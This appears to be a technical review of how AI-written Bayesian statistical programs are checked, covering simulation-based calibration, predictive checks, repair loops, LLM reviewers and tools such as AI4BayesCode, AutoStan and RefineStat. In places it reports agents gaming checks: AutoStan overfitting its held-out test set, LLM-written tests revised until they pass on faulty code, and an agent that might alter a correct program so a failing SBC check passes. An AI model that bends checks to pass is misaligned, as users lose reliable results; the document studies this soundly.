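Xu and colleagues prepared 20 pairs of programs. Both programs in a pair are for the same kind of data, but one is faulty. The pairs cover ten model families, including linear regression, counts, survival times and time series, and 14 types of fault. Ten simulated data sets per pair gave 200 test cases. Every faulty program runs and passes ordinary software unit tests.

In six of the 20 pairs, a competent programmer could spot the fault in the code without seeing the data, such as a noise standard deviation fixed at 0.05. In the other 14, the faulty program uses a standard method that is wrong for these data, such as a Poisson model for counts that vary as much as the shop's complaints.

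The full check rejects a program if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. R-hat is at least 1.05, or the sampler reports more than 15 divergences.
2. A summary of the data, such as the mean, standard deviation, maximum or number of zeros, falls in the top or bottom 1% of the posterior predictive simulations.
3. The average log density of the held-out observations is more than 0.15 below the correct program's.

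The Poisson model for the complaints would meet the second and third conditions, since its held-out score is about 0.4 per count below the negative binomial's.

The table shows how well different combinations of checks did.

| Checks | Faulty programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| SBC | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks | 56% | 0% |
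| Held-out density, compared with the correct program | 59% | 0% |
| Posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics | 62% | 2% |
| The same two and SBC | 62% | 2% |
| The same three and a comparison with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same three and an automated search among standard models | 78% | 2% |
| Full check, with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

The 88% is an upper bound because it relies on having the correct program, and an analyst who had that would use it. Without the correct program, the checks caught 62 to 78% of the faults. The 78% comes from fitting a small library of standard models to the same data and using the best held-out score as the benchmark. This probably works better here than it would in practice, because most of the correct programs are standard models.

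Detection also depends on how many false alarms the analyst accepts. When Xu and colleagues combined the results into a single score, it caught 76% of the faults with 1% false alarms and 91% with 5%. They also chose a threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half, where it caught 80% with 1% false alarms.

The pattern of failures helped identify the fault. For example, too many zeros suggests a missing term for extra zeros, and divergences suggest a bad parameterization. Simple rules like these identified the right type of fault in 61% of the 176 cases that the full check caught, and the right type was among the top two guesses in 77%. The main confusion was among faults that make the simulated data vary too little.

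### Why SBC found almost nothing

SBC flagged the same share of faulty and correct programs, so its alarms did not distinguish them, and adding it to the other checks did not improve detection. The theory predicts this result for the benchmark. In 13 of the 20 pairs, the faulty program is coherent but the data come from a different process, a mismatch SBC can't detect. Only one pair, the centred hierarchical model, has a sampling fault.

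The other six pairs have faults that are visible in the code. SBC might have caught some of them, such as the fixed noise standard deviation, but the study simulated its SBC data from the program under test. The benchmark also contains no wrong Jacobians, swapped indices or faulty Gibbs updates, the errors SBC finds best. The 5% therefore doesn't measure how well SBC finds coding errors, but it does confirm that an AI analyst can't use SBC to choose a likelihood. This matters because wrong likelihoods were among the most common faults in the programs that language models wrote from scratch.

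The full check, by contrast, did worse on faults that are visible in the code. It caught 93% of the invisible ones, but the reported rates imply that it caught only about 46 of the 60 cases with visible ones. Nearly all the misses were errors in the link, which a reviewer could find by reading one line of the program.

The benchmark is also easier than real work because its headline results cover only small, classical models with few parameters. Xu and colleagues tried finite mixtures and a small Bayesian neural network but left them out because the sampler struggled even with the correct program, which the check would then have flagged. They acknowledge that the false alarm rate is therefore higher than 2% for models that are hard to fit. The mixtures failed because of label switching, which Modrák removed from his model of animal counts by ordering the two means, so a better reference program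 might have kept them in the benchmark.

### Programs that language models wrote from scratch

For the second test, nine language models each wrote 45 programs across nine types of task. The task descriptions gave no hint about the right distribution. Xu and colleagues compared each program's held-out predictive density with that of a correct program for the same task. The last column below is the share of programs that ran multiplied by the share of those that were sound.

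| Model | Ran | Misspecified, of those that ran | Ran and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 35% | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 86% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 18% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 17% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 24% | 76% |

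The study's text gives the share of programs that ran as 79 to 89%, but its table shows a range of 74 to 100%. Whether a program ran was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Every program by Gemini 3.1 Pro ran, but about a quarter were misspecified. The same share of programs ran for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-4.1's programs were wrong more than twice as often.

The rates for individual models are imprecise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 15% is about six programs out of 40, so its true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 29%. The plausible range for GPT-4o-mini is 32 to 63%. The difference between the two models is probably real, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

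AI agents make silent errors at similar rates in simpler tasks. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) describes agents that wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the worst of four set-ups, 46 of the 71 programs that ran gave a wrong answer, and 39 of those had selected the wrong rows. In the best set-up, 18 of 87 were wrong, mostly because of wrong units or the wrong shape of result.

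### What a passed unit test does to the repair

An AI analyst usually writes a program, runs checks on it and revises it in response. Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in this loop, with up to three rounds of repair. One experiment used planted faults, and the other used faulty programs that the models had written themselves.

The messages differed in what they told the model about the fault:

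- In the "no feedback" condition, the message said that the model might be misspecified and asked for a corrected version.
- Unit-test feedback reported that all the tests had passed.
- Calibration feedback described the misfit in plain language, for example that the spread of the real data was far out in the tail of the simulations. It didn't name the distribution that would fix it.

The second experiment added three stronger alternatives. One gave the language model the unit-test result and summary statistics of the data, one gave it a general checklist for Bayesian analysis, and one gave it another language model's review of the program.

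| Feedback | Planted faults repaired (228 runs) | Models' own faulty programs repaired (98 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 27% | 36% |
| No feedback | 36% | 46% |
| All tests pass, with a data summary | not tested | 46% |
| Bayesian checklist | not tested | 63% |
| Review by a language model | not tested | 71% |
| Calibration feedback | 46% | 84% |

Xu and colleagues compared pairs of feedback types using McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where one type succeeded and the other failed. On the planted faults, calibration feedback succeeded in 42 cases where giving no feedback failed, and the reverse happened in 19. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Unit-test feedback did worse than no feedback, succeeding in 10 cases where no feedback failed and failing in 29 where no feedback succeeded (p = 0.003). On the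 models' own programs, calibration feedback did better than the language-model review (p = 0.029) and every other type (p < 0.001 for each).

These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because they treat the runs as independent. The 228 runs on planted faults involve only four faults, all invisible in the code, so they cannot show whether calibration feedback happens to suit those four. The 98 programs come from nine types of task.

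Results for individual models rest on even less data. Most models had three runs per fault, or 12 for each kind of feedback. GPT-5.1's improvement from 33% to 92%, the most striking in the study, is a change from 4 successes in 12 runs to 11 in 12.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 25% of the planted faults after being told "all tests pass" and 75% with no feedback, which suggests that a report of passing tests can stop a model from looking for a fault. But the "no feedback" message itself hints at a fault, so the comparison doesn't show that running unit tests is worse than saying nothing. The study describes unit-test feedback as never better than none, but its table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro repairing 75% of the planted faults with it and 58% without.

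The agents in the Eurostat study could retry only when a program failed to run, so retries could not fix a program that ran but returned a wrong number. When the agent saw an error report, 14 of 20 retries gave exactly the right answer, compared with 10 of 15 when it started again without one. The error report made little difference, though these numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

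Checks on the content of each step reduce silent errors. Yan and colleagues built software that checks data operations, and it lowered the share of an agent's delivered results that were silently wrong from 41.8% to 28.1%.

### Which models benefit from calibration feedback?

The pooled 84% hides large differences between models. It excludes the two weakest, which the study says couldn't act on any feedback. But GPT-4o-mini, the weakest writer in the table, repaired 41% of its own programs with no feedback and only 18% with calibration feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro repaired all of its programs with no feedback and 71% with calibration feedback, which contradicts the study's statement that calibration was the best signal for every capable model.

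The diagnostics helped mid-strength language models most. The weakest models received a description of the fault but couldn't identify which distribution would fix it. Putting the diagnostics in plain language helped these models a little, raising the repair rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model, from 33% with raw diagnostic numbers to 50%. Among the strongest models, GPT-5.5 repaired 83% of the planted faults with or without the diagnostics.

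Newer models have overtaken all of those in the study. Xu and colleagues argue that their conclusions still hold because they compare kinds of feedback within the same model. But the comparison does depend on ability, because the advantage of calibration feedback disappeared for GPT-5.5. Newer models may need it less for familiar faults, such as using a Poisson model for counts that vary more than it allows, but perhaps just as much for unfamiliar ones.

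In the published algorithm, the loop also uses the full check to decide when a program is good enough to stop, which includes a comparison with the correct program. A real analyst would not have that program, so the repair rates are probably optimistic for every kind of feedback.

### Reviewers that read the analysis

Reading a program takes much less compute than fitting it hundreds of times, and recent language models are good at it. In the repair experiment, the reviewing model received the program and a summary of the data. Its feedback led to the same repair rate as calibration feedback for five of the nine language models. Calibration feedback had a higher repair rate in the pooled results, mainly because of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-flash.

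The strongest result for automated review comes from economics. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) study how well language models find errors in policy evaluation papers, which estimate the effects of policies such as taxes or subsidies. Their project used AI to generate 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, far more than they could check by hand. They classified research errors and measured what share of errors of those types each model detected. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, up from around 30% for the first reasoning models about 18 months earlier. In July, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

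The 99% detection rate applies to papers that each contain one error. Detection fell when a paper contained several, which is more likely in a long analysis by an AI agent. The reviewers' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still needed human review. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of reported errors that are real, on an earlier model, so the false alarm rate of the model with 99% detection is unknown.

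Other benchmarks have produced lower figures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in the text, equations, numbers and citations of recent preprints. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted errors in psychology papers, including statistical mistakes and missing information. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave models both a paper and its code and asked where the two disagreed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a 2025 benchmark, used errors serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions.

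| Benchmark | Errors | Best single reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | One error in each policy paper | 99% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted in 15 astrophysics papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted in 15 machine learning papers | 81% |
| Litvak | 100 planted in 10 psychology papers | 71% |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | 92 real mismatches between paper and code | 47% |
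| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | 91 real errors in 83 published papers | 21% |

The figures aren't directly comparable because the reviewers differ in age and the errors differ in difficulty, but planted errors appear to be easier to find than real ones. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also planted 543 mismatches, and GPT-5 found 70% of them, well above the best score on the real ones. GPT-5 had written the planted mismatches itself, which probably helped it, but the other models also did better on planted mismatches. The difficulty depends partly on who plants the errors. The models found nearly all the planted errors in the first version of Litvak's benchmark, so he made the errors subtler.

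None of these benchmarks consists of probabilistic programs with faults like those Xu and colleagues planted, so the 99% for reviewers and the 88% for calibration checks can't be ranked against each other. The task in *SciCoQA* is the closest to checking whether a program matches the requested model, but its code is much longer than a typical Stan program, and detection got worse as the input grew. *SciCoQA* also excludes plain bugs by design.

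### What readers find and what they miss

Missing information is the hardest thing to notice. In the psychology papers, the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions, such as a removed statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Code has the same problem, since a forgotten prior or term leaves no faulty line to find. SBC can expose such omissions if the simulator contains the missing part.

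Simulation is also better than review at catching errors in long derivations, such as the one that produced the wrong Jacobian for ordered proportions, because a reviewer would have to repeat the derivation and could make the same mistake.

A reviewer that can run code finds more errors than one that only reads. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions for reviewing the astrophysics papers with and without tools. It found 79% of the numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could write and run Python scripts. For mathematical errors, it found 55% without tools and 71% with them. There were about 45 errors of each type, so both gaps could be partly due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 61% of all the errors in these papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%.

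In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review*, Lee, Szegda and colleagues (2026) had four versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each review the same 72 complete statistical analyses from a graduate course at the University of Michigan. The students had fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to time series. The agents could read and run the source code. The agent without special instructions repeatedly flagged programs that ran but computed the wrong quantity. One program counted recoveries where the model needed new infections. In another, the algorithm that calculates the likelihood had received simulated data instead of the real data.

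SBC would miss that second error. The agent also caught data loaded in reverse order and a yearly cycle of 365 days for share prices, although a year has only about 252 trading days. Lee and colleagues describe the agents' technical findings as plausible, so some may be false alarms.

The agents did worse on interpretation. They raised only 32 to 36% of the issues in the human reviews, which the course instructor had checked. All four agents missed 271 of the human reviewers' points, 77 of which concerned what a statistical result meant. In some cases, the likelihood was nearly flat across a range of parameter values. The human reviewers recognised that the data couldn't determine the parameter, while the agents attributed the flat likelihood to a failed optimisation. A recovery study on a much larger simulated sample could show which explanation is right.

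Detailed instructions changed which errors the agents looked for but did not improve their overall agreement with the human reviewers. One agent, given a checklist for this type of analysis, noted that a simpler benchmark model was missing in about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester. The agent without the checklist never mentioned the missing benchmarks but was better at finding errors in the code.

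False-alarm rates vary between systems. Most of the reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested had false-positive rates below 10% on papers without planted errors, and the main cause was correct mathematics flagged as wrong. Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the mismatches that models reported but that were not in their own list. Of these, 94% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 86% of GPT-5's were genuine, so these models missed far more mismatches than they falsely reported. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the systems that caught more errors in his test generally also made more comments.

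Different AI reviewers miss different errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors in the psychology papers for about $0.30 per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no more errors. An AI analyst that repeatedly reviews its own program is therefore likely to keep missing the same faults, while an AI reviewer from another company may find some of them.

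## How do AI modelling systems check their own work?

Several published systems have a language model write a statistical program, test it and decide whether to keep it. Most base this decision on convergence diagnostics and how well the program predicts data. One of them, AI4BayesCode, also simulates data from known parameter values but doesn't compare the estimates with those values. None of the systems runs SBC before it accepts a program.

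### Questions before the first line of code

Zou and colleagues built AI4BayesCode on top of existing coding agents. The agent splits a model into blocks, one for each parameter or group of parameters, and picks a sampling algorithm from a library for each block. It then writes only the density that each block should follow, so it doesn't have to program an algorithm such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from scratch.

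The agent questions the user first. In one demonstration, the user wants a regression that sets some coefficients to zero. The agent asks whether those coefficients should be exactly zero or only very close to it, whether to include an intercept, and how many attempts it may make if validation fails. For each missing prior, it offers several options and recommends one. It then shows the formulas, a diagram of how the quantities depend on one another and a summary table, and waits for the user's confirmation. One formula is labelled "Rate parameterization", which could help the user catch a confusion between rate and scale.

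This stage lets the user check whether the formulas describe the model they want, which SBC and other tests on simulated data cannot establish. But the user approves only the formulas, not the code. The recommended prior for the noise standard deviation is also 1/σ, which is improper, so ordinary SBC cannot be run on the resulting model. The half-normal alternative would allow SBC if the user chose a fixed width, but the agent suggests a width of 2.5 times the standard deviation of the data, which changes with every simulated data set.

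### The checklist and the runtime test

Once the code compiles, the agent goes through a checklist of 26 items. Many concern mistakes that change the posterior without stopping the program. For example, the agent checks for a parameter that never enters the density, which the program would silently sample from its prior. Other items concern speed or software design, such as whether the code has a comment justifying each Gibbs update.

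The agent writes the gradient of each log density by hand, because automatic differentiation at every step would be too slow. As one of its checks, the validator compares this gradient with an automatically computed one at a set of test points. This catches calculus mistakes, but not errors in the density itself. If the agent typed the wrong noise standard deviation in the density, the two gradients would still match, because both would be correct for the wrong density.

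The program then has to pass a runtime test on one data set simulated from the model:

1. The sampler runs for ten steps to show that its functions work.
2. Two chains each run for 4,000 warm-up steps and 4,000 draws. R-hat must be below 1.05 for every parameter. If it isn't, the chains get a second chance with 20,000 of each. The program also fails if, after such a longer run, its effective sample size is below 0.5% of the number of draws.
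3. The agent compares the simulated data with predictions from the fitted model. For continuous data, it uses the mean, the standard deviation and the two quartiles. The program fails if at least two of them fall outside their 90% predictive intervals, and one outside produces only a warning. For yes-or-no outcomes, only the mean counts.
4. A diagnostic for cross-validation can add a warning but can't fail the program.

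The true parameter values are available for this data set, but the decision does not depend on their ranks or their distance from the estimates. Using them would help only a little, since a single data set is weak evidence about a program. The predictive summaries are also a weak test. If the simulator draws θ from the prior, a program for the ten readings that ignores the data and returns draws from that same prior passes about nine times in ten, with an R-hat close to 1.

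The mistyped `normal(theta, 4)` would do even better. The program predicts readings with a standard deviation of 4, so the observed standard deviation, near 2, would usually fall below the predicted interval. The mean and quartiles of ten readings would nearly always stay inside their intervals, so the program would pass with a warning. With 100 simulated readings, at least one quartile would usually fail too. For small data sets, the system therefore depends on the agent to notice the error under the first checklist item, which covers wrong parameterizations.

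### What 136 accepted samplers show

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 136 models, 120 of them from posteriordb, a public collection of Bayesian models with reference programs. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one sampler for each model from a description in words. All 136 samplers passed validation within five attempts, and most needed fewer than three.

The team then tested each model much more thoroughly than the system had. They simulated 100 data sets per model, ran the AI's sampler and the reference program on each, and computed R-hat across the two chains to measure whether the programs agreed. The median R-hat over the 100 data sets was at most 1.01 for 135 of the models.

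That is strong evidence for most of the samplers, but a threshold of 1.01 allows small errors. In the ten-readings example, a sampler that left out one reading would typically agree with a correct one to within 1.01. Many of the models had values below 1.001, which leave much less room for error. A median also hides failures on a minority of the data sets, and the coverage of the 95% intervals suggests that there were some.

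| Model | Agent | AI's sampler | Reference program |
|---|---|---|---|
| mesquite (a regression) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 56% |
| covid19imperial_v2 (an epidemic) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 58% |
| normal_mixture | Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 75% |
| arma11 (a time series) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% | 89% |
| gp_pois_regr (a smooth curve through counts) | GPT-5.5 | 80% | 95% |

Coverage is far too low in the first three rows, but it is equally low for the established program, so it doesn't indicate an AI error. The most likely cause is that the simulation scripts use true values that are unlikely under the priors. For the same reason, a correct program in the ten-readings example covers a true θ of 3 only about half the time.

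The last row comes from a smaller run on 16 models, in which Zou and colleagues used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 instead. The sampler passed validation, and its median R-hat against the reference was 1.001, but its intervals contained the truth 15 percentage points less often than the reference's did. With 100 data sets, chance doesn't explain a gap that large. The sampler may go wrong on about a fifth of the data sets, which would barely change the median R-hat. In the fourth row, the reference program has the lower coverage, so even an expert's program is not a perfect standard.

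Drawing the true values from the priors would have taken the same amount of computing, and each model's coverage should then have been 95%. A shortfall would have been evidence against the sampler, even without a reference program to compare it with. About three quarters of the AI's samplers took less than 20 seconds per data set, so 100 fits would take about half an hour on one processor. For those models, a modest SBC run could be part of the acceptance test whenever the priors are proper.

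### How much does the validation add?

Zou and colleagues measured the effect of validation by having the agent write five samplers for each of 16 models without the checklist or the runtime test, then applying both afterwards. Of the 80 samplers, 43 passed the checklist, and 28 of those also passed the runtime test. Three models accounted for 11 of the 15 runtime failures.

The team concludes that systematic validation is essential. The experiment shows that the agent's first drafts often break the system's rules, but it doesn't show how many of the 52 rejected samplers were wrong, because the team didn't compare those with the reference programs. A sampler without the required comment about its Gibbs update might still draw from the correct posterior. A runtime failure doesn't always mean there is a bug, since poor diagnostics may also come from a weakly identified model. Measuring the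 coverage of the rejected samplers would show which rejections were needed.

A comparison with plain prompting suggests that part of the benefit will shrink as language models improve. Zou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 for the same samplers directly, without the library, the questions or the checks. It produced no runnable program for two of the statistical models, and the median R-hat was 1.01 or higher for 23 others. For one small neural network, the 95% intervals contained the true values 11% of the time, compared with 93% for the reference. With Claude Opus 5, only seven models had a median R-hat of 1.01 or higher. The full system had one, using the older Opus 4.7.

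Zou and colleagues warn that a sampler that passes every check may still contain silent errors. They recommend using the system for rapid exploration and checking a sampler further, ideally against an established language such as Stan, before using it for a confirmatory analysis.

### Keeping whatever predicts better

*AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gives a coding agent a data set, a short description and 56 lines of general instructions. The agent writes a Stan program and runs a script that returns the sampler diagnostics and a score. The score is the negative average log predictive density of the held-out observations, so lower is better. The agent keeps a change if it helps and otherwise reverts it. It stops after three attempts in a row without improvement, or 20 in total. File permissions prevent it from reading the held-out data.

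In the main test, Dürr simulated 500 observations from a sine curve with uneven noise and turned about 6% of them into outliers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first program assumed a straight line and normal errors, and scored 2.16 (lower is better). Allowing for outliers and a curved mean cut the score to 1.32, and after 11 revisions it was 1.23. A program that used the true curve and noise would have scored 1.14. Claude's estimates of the sine curve's frequency and the share of outliers were also close to the true values.

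Dürr could make that comparison because he had simulated the data, but the agent made its decisions without seeing the true values. In another test, each of 15 groups followed its own straight line, and the agent accepted a model in which every line bends at zero. The bend improved the score by 0.010 per observation, or about 0.76 over the 75 held-out observations, which means the data were roughly twice as probable under the bent lines. That is slight evidence, and the agent had already tried nine other changes on the same observations. On another data set, the final program scored better than the true model, a clear sign of fitting to the test data. Dürr reports both as overfitting and suggests cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time.

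In a Stan forum thread about *AutoStan*, one user raised the same concern about overfitting and added that such models become hard to explain. The user wouldn't leave the choice of components entirely to the agent, because agents "do make silly things".

*RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) uses similar signals to steer small language models, with at most eight billion parameters. As the model writes a PyMC program, software checks each statement and makes the model rewrite any that names a nonexistent distribution, uses the wrong argument name or refers to an undefined variable. These checks raised the share of programs that ran from about 10% to 45–50%.

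The system then checks each program that runs with seven diagnostics: R-hat, two kinds of effective sample size, divergences, a measure of how well the sampler moves between regions, and two on the predictive score. A program needs to pass five. If it passes fewer, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior. The system selects the accepted program with the highest estimated predictive score.

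Requiring programs to pass only five of the seven diagnostics lets through some with visible sampling trouble. On the data from eight schools, programs by one small language model averaged 102 divergences and an effective sample size of 219, but still met the threshold. Their predictive score of −30.68 was almost the same as the −30.70 of an expert's program, so it did not reveal the problem. A poor statistical model can also pass all seven diagnostics. On measurements of 27 dugongs, the same language model's programs passed all seven but scored 8.35, compared with 22.43 for the expert's program.

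Kanda and colleagues introduce their method with a program that passes `sigma**2` where PyMC requires a standard deviation. Their rule would probably accept this program, because the argument name is valid, the value is positive and the sampler runs without problems. As with the same error in Stan, the predictions hardly change and only the reported sigma is wrong, and the rule never checks sigma against a known value.

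### Translations and written instructions

Bob Carpenter's statistics blog post *Alchemize* describes a project from the consultancy PyMC Labs. A language model translates a PyMC program into a faster language such as Rust, then revises the translation until its log density and gradient match the original's.

If the original program can be trusted, this test is far more sensitive than SBC. Suppose a translation of the ten-readings program uses a noise standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, and the readings average 1.4. At θ = 0, the original's gradient is 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5, and the translation's is 0.625 × 1.4 = 0.875. One evaluation reveals the mistake, while SBC on the likelihood needs about 55 simulated data sets. But if the original PyMC program already contains the 4, the translation reproduces it, and the test misses the mistake because the gradients match. A commenter adds that agreement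 on some inputs can't prove agreement on all inputs.

The same post points to a skill, or set of written instructions for agents, that Chris Fonnesbeck wrote for using PyMC. Carpenter compares such instructions to a textbook for a bot and says he has no idea how much they improve on the baseline. Instructions can tell an agent to run a check, but they can't by themselves stop it from accepting a program that fails. In a comment, one reader described testing Claude Opus 4.6 unaided, with the reader's own skill for Bayesian workflow, and with a paper on the subject. The agent with the skill was best at recovering the process behind the data, though not by a wide margin. The reader gave no figures, and the effect of Fonnesbeck's skill remains unmeasured because the test didn't include it.

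### A case study checked by reading

In *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo's inclined plane experiment*, Carpenter (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a complete example of estimating gravity from Galileo's experiment with an inclined plane and a water clock. The prompt took a couple of minutes to type, and Claude produced the mathematics, a simulator, a Stan program and the text in under five minutes. Carpenter judged the result by reading it and would have given a student an A for it.

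The simulator in this example takes a value for gravity and the fit returns an estimate of it, so a reader can compare the two. But the agent was asked to summarise only one fit, and one fit is weak evidence that the program is correct. An expert reader is a better safeguard here, because the model is short and the physics is familiar. Asking the agent to repeat the simulation 100 times would test whether the intervals have the right width, and for a model this small it would probably add only a few minutes of computing.

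### Is a good predictive score enough?

Dürr's paper ends by claiming that the held-out score and the sampler diagnostics "are all you need". There is a good case for this when the goal is prediction. On average, the true distribution of new data gets the best score, so an agent can't improve its score in the long run by exaggerating or understating the uncertainty. The score also uses real data, needs no simulator, and reveals a wrong likelihood, which SBC can't do.

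A claim that a model predicts well needs to include its diagnostics. On one data set, RefineStat's unassisted baseline produced a program with a better predictive score than the expert's, −21.61 against −26.53. But the program's R-hat was 4.13, so its chains had not converged and the score was meaningless.

Accurate predictions don't show that a program's parameter values are correct, because programs with different values can make the same predictions. The table adds predictions for three programs from the recovery study with 1,000 readings and a true θ of 2.

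| Program | Prediction for the next reading | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.99 ± 2.00 | 1.99 ± 0.06 |
| Wrong fixed offset | 2.00 ± 2.00 | 1.00 ± 0.06 |
| Unknown offset | 2.00 ± 2.00 | 1.00 ± 0.71 |

No amount of held-out data would help an agent choose between these three programs, and all of them would have clean or nearly clean diagnostics. Any of them can be used to forecast the next reading, but only the first can be used to learn the value of θ, and a recovery study would show this immediately.

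Held-out scores can also favour a model that is bad for inference. Suppose an agent is fitting the regression in which a second cause affects both treatment and outcome, and its effect on the outcome is a fifth of the treatment's. This time the data set records the second cause, so the agent has to decide whether to include it. Leaving it out cuts the coverage of the treatment's 90% interval to about 60%. But it reduces predictive accuracy so little that, with 100 observations for fitting and 100 held out, the model without it scores better about one time in three.

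Dürr accepts part of this. He says that priors tuned to the data are acceptable when prediction is the main goal, and that anyone interested in "genuine inference" can replace them with their true beliefs and rerun the sampler. That final run would repair less than he suggests. New priors would leave the bends in the 15 lines, so a user would find two slopes for each group where the true process has one. They could also keep the sampler from converging. In the outlier example, the agent fixed the spread of the outliers at 10 after looking at the data, and an attempt to estimate it instead raised R-hat to 1.52.

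The two kinds of check can be run in sequence. In a reply to Carpenter's post on Alchemize, one modeller describes a routine of simulating fake data to see whether the fit recovers the true parameters, perhaps running SBC, and then checking the fit to the real data. An automated loop could run the same checks on the program it finally selects.

Testing only the program would miss the effects of model selection, which can distort the intervals even when the code is correct. Testing both requires running the entire loop, including the language model, on many data sets simulated from known parameter values and counting how often the final intervals contain those values. Dürr's six experiments generated about 220,000 output tokens, an average of about 37,000 each. Repeating an average experiment a hundred times would therefore take nearly four million tokens, plus up to 2,000 model fits. That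 is practical when a fit takes seconds, but not for his largest data set, where some fits took 50 minutes.

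## Can the same AI write both the simulator and the model?

An AI analyst can write a simulator as quickly as it writes the model. But SBC only checks whether the two agree, so it can miss a misunderstanding that the AI has written into both.

### One mistake in two files

Suppose someone tells an AI analyst that the laboratory's instrument has "a noise of 4". The 4 is a variance, but the analyst takes it for a standard deviation and writes `normal(theta, 4)`. The SBC result then depends on the simulator. The table gives the coverage of the 90% interval over many simulated data sets and the program's estimate (posterior mean ± standard deviation) from ten real readings that average 1.4.

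| Noise SD in the simulator | Noise SD in the program | Coverage in SBC | Estimate from the real readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 90% | 1.00 ± 0.53 |
| 2 | 4 | 95% | 0.54 ± 0.78 |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 1.00 ± 0.53 |
| 4 | 4 | 90% | 0.54 ± 0.78 |

When both files contain the 4, they describe the same model, so the ranks of θ, the log-likelihood and every other quantity are uniform. Parameter recovery looks right too: with 1,000 simulated readings and a true θ of 2, the estimates average 1.97 and the 90% intervals contain the truth 89% of the time. The real analysis still reaches the wrong conclusion, because its 90% interval runs from −0.75 to 1.83 and includes zero, while the correct one runs from 0.12 to 1.88 and excludes it.

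SBC can even lead an agent to this result. If only the simulator contains the 4, the check fails even though the program is correct. An agent told to make the check pass might then change the program to match the simulator. After a failure, the analyst has to reread the description of the instrument before editing either file.

Comparing the simulated readings with the real ones would expose this mistake. Ten readings from an instrument with a noise standard deviation of 4 would have a standard deviation of 2 or less only about 1% of the time. Other shared mistakes cannot be detected from the data. If the simulator and the program are both built on the false assumption that the instrument reads 1 too high, the estimate of θ from the same real readings drops from 1.00 to 0.29, but SBC passes and the model's predictions still match the readings. Only someone who knows how the laboratory calibrated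 the instrument could notice the mistake.

### What the simulator's author has seen

A passed check is stronger evidence the more separate the simulator is from the program. The check is weakest when they are the same code. PyMC and NumPyro can draw artificial data from the program itself, which saves writing a simulator, but any mistake in the program's assumptions then shapes the data too. The check therefore tests only the sampler, as in the SBC runs by Xu and colleagues.

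A separate simulator written by the same language model is better, but it may contain the same mistakes as the program. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8 to 17% of the tests treated the faulty behaviour as correct, so they would fail once someone fixed the fault. Only 2.4 to 4.8% exposed the fault.

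The procedure contributed to this result, because the model could revise each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty code. An agent that adjusts its simulator until SBC passes is doing much the same thing. After later changes to the libraries, 83 to 91% of the bad tests still protected the fault.

Tests catch more faults when their author hasn't seen the faulty code. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026), tests that language models wrote after faulty code detected 14% of the faults. Charoosaei and colleagues report a comparable rate of 25% without that influence. Stronger reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code caught the bug, and reasoning models tended to write more tests that confirmed it.

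An experiment in *Coding Triangle* (2025) suggests that the code that turns parameters into data is the part of a simulator that most needs a separate author. Language models solved programming problems and then wrote test cases for their own solutions. When the models chose the inputs but a correct solution supplied the expected outputs, the solutions' pass rate was at most 5% above their rate on the official tests. When the models wrote the outputs too, the excess reached 40%. In SBC, the true parameter values correspond to the inputs and the simulated data to the outputs. The models' own tests still caught some of their errors, so a simulator written by the same model is better than none.

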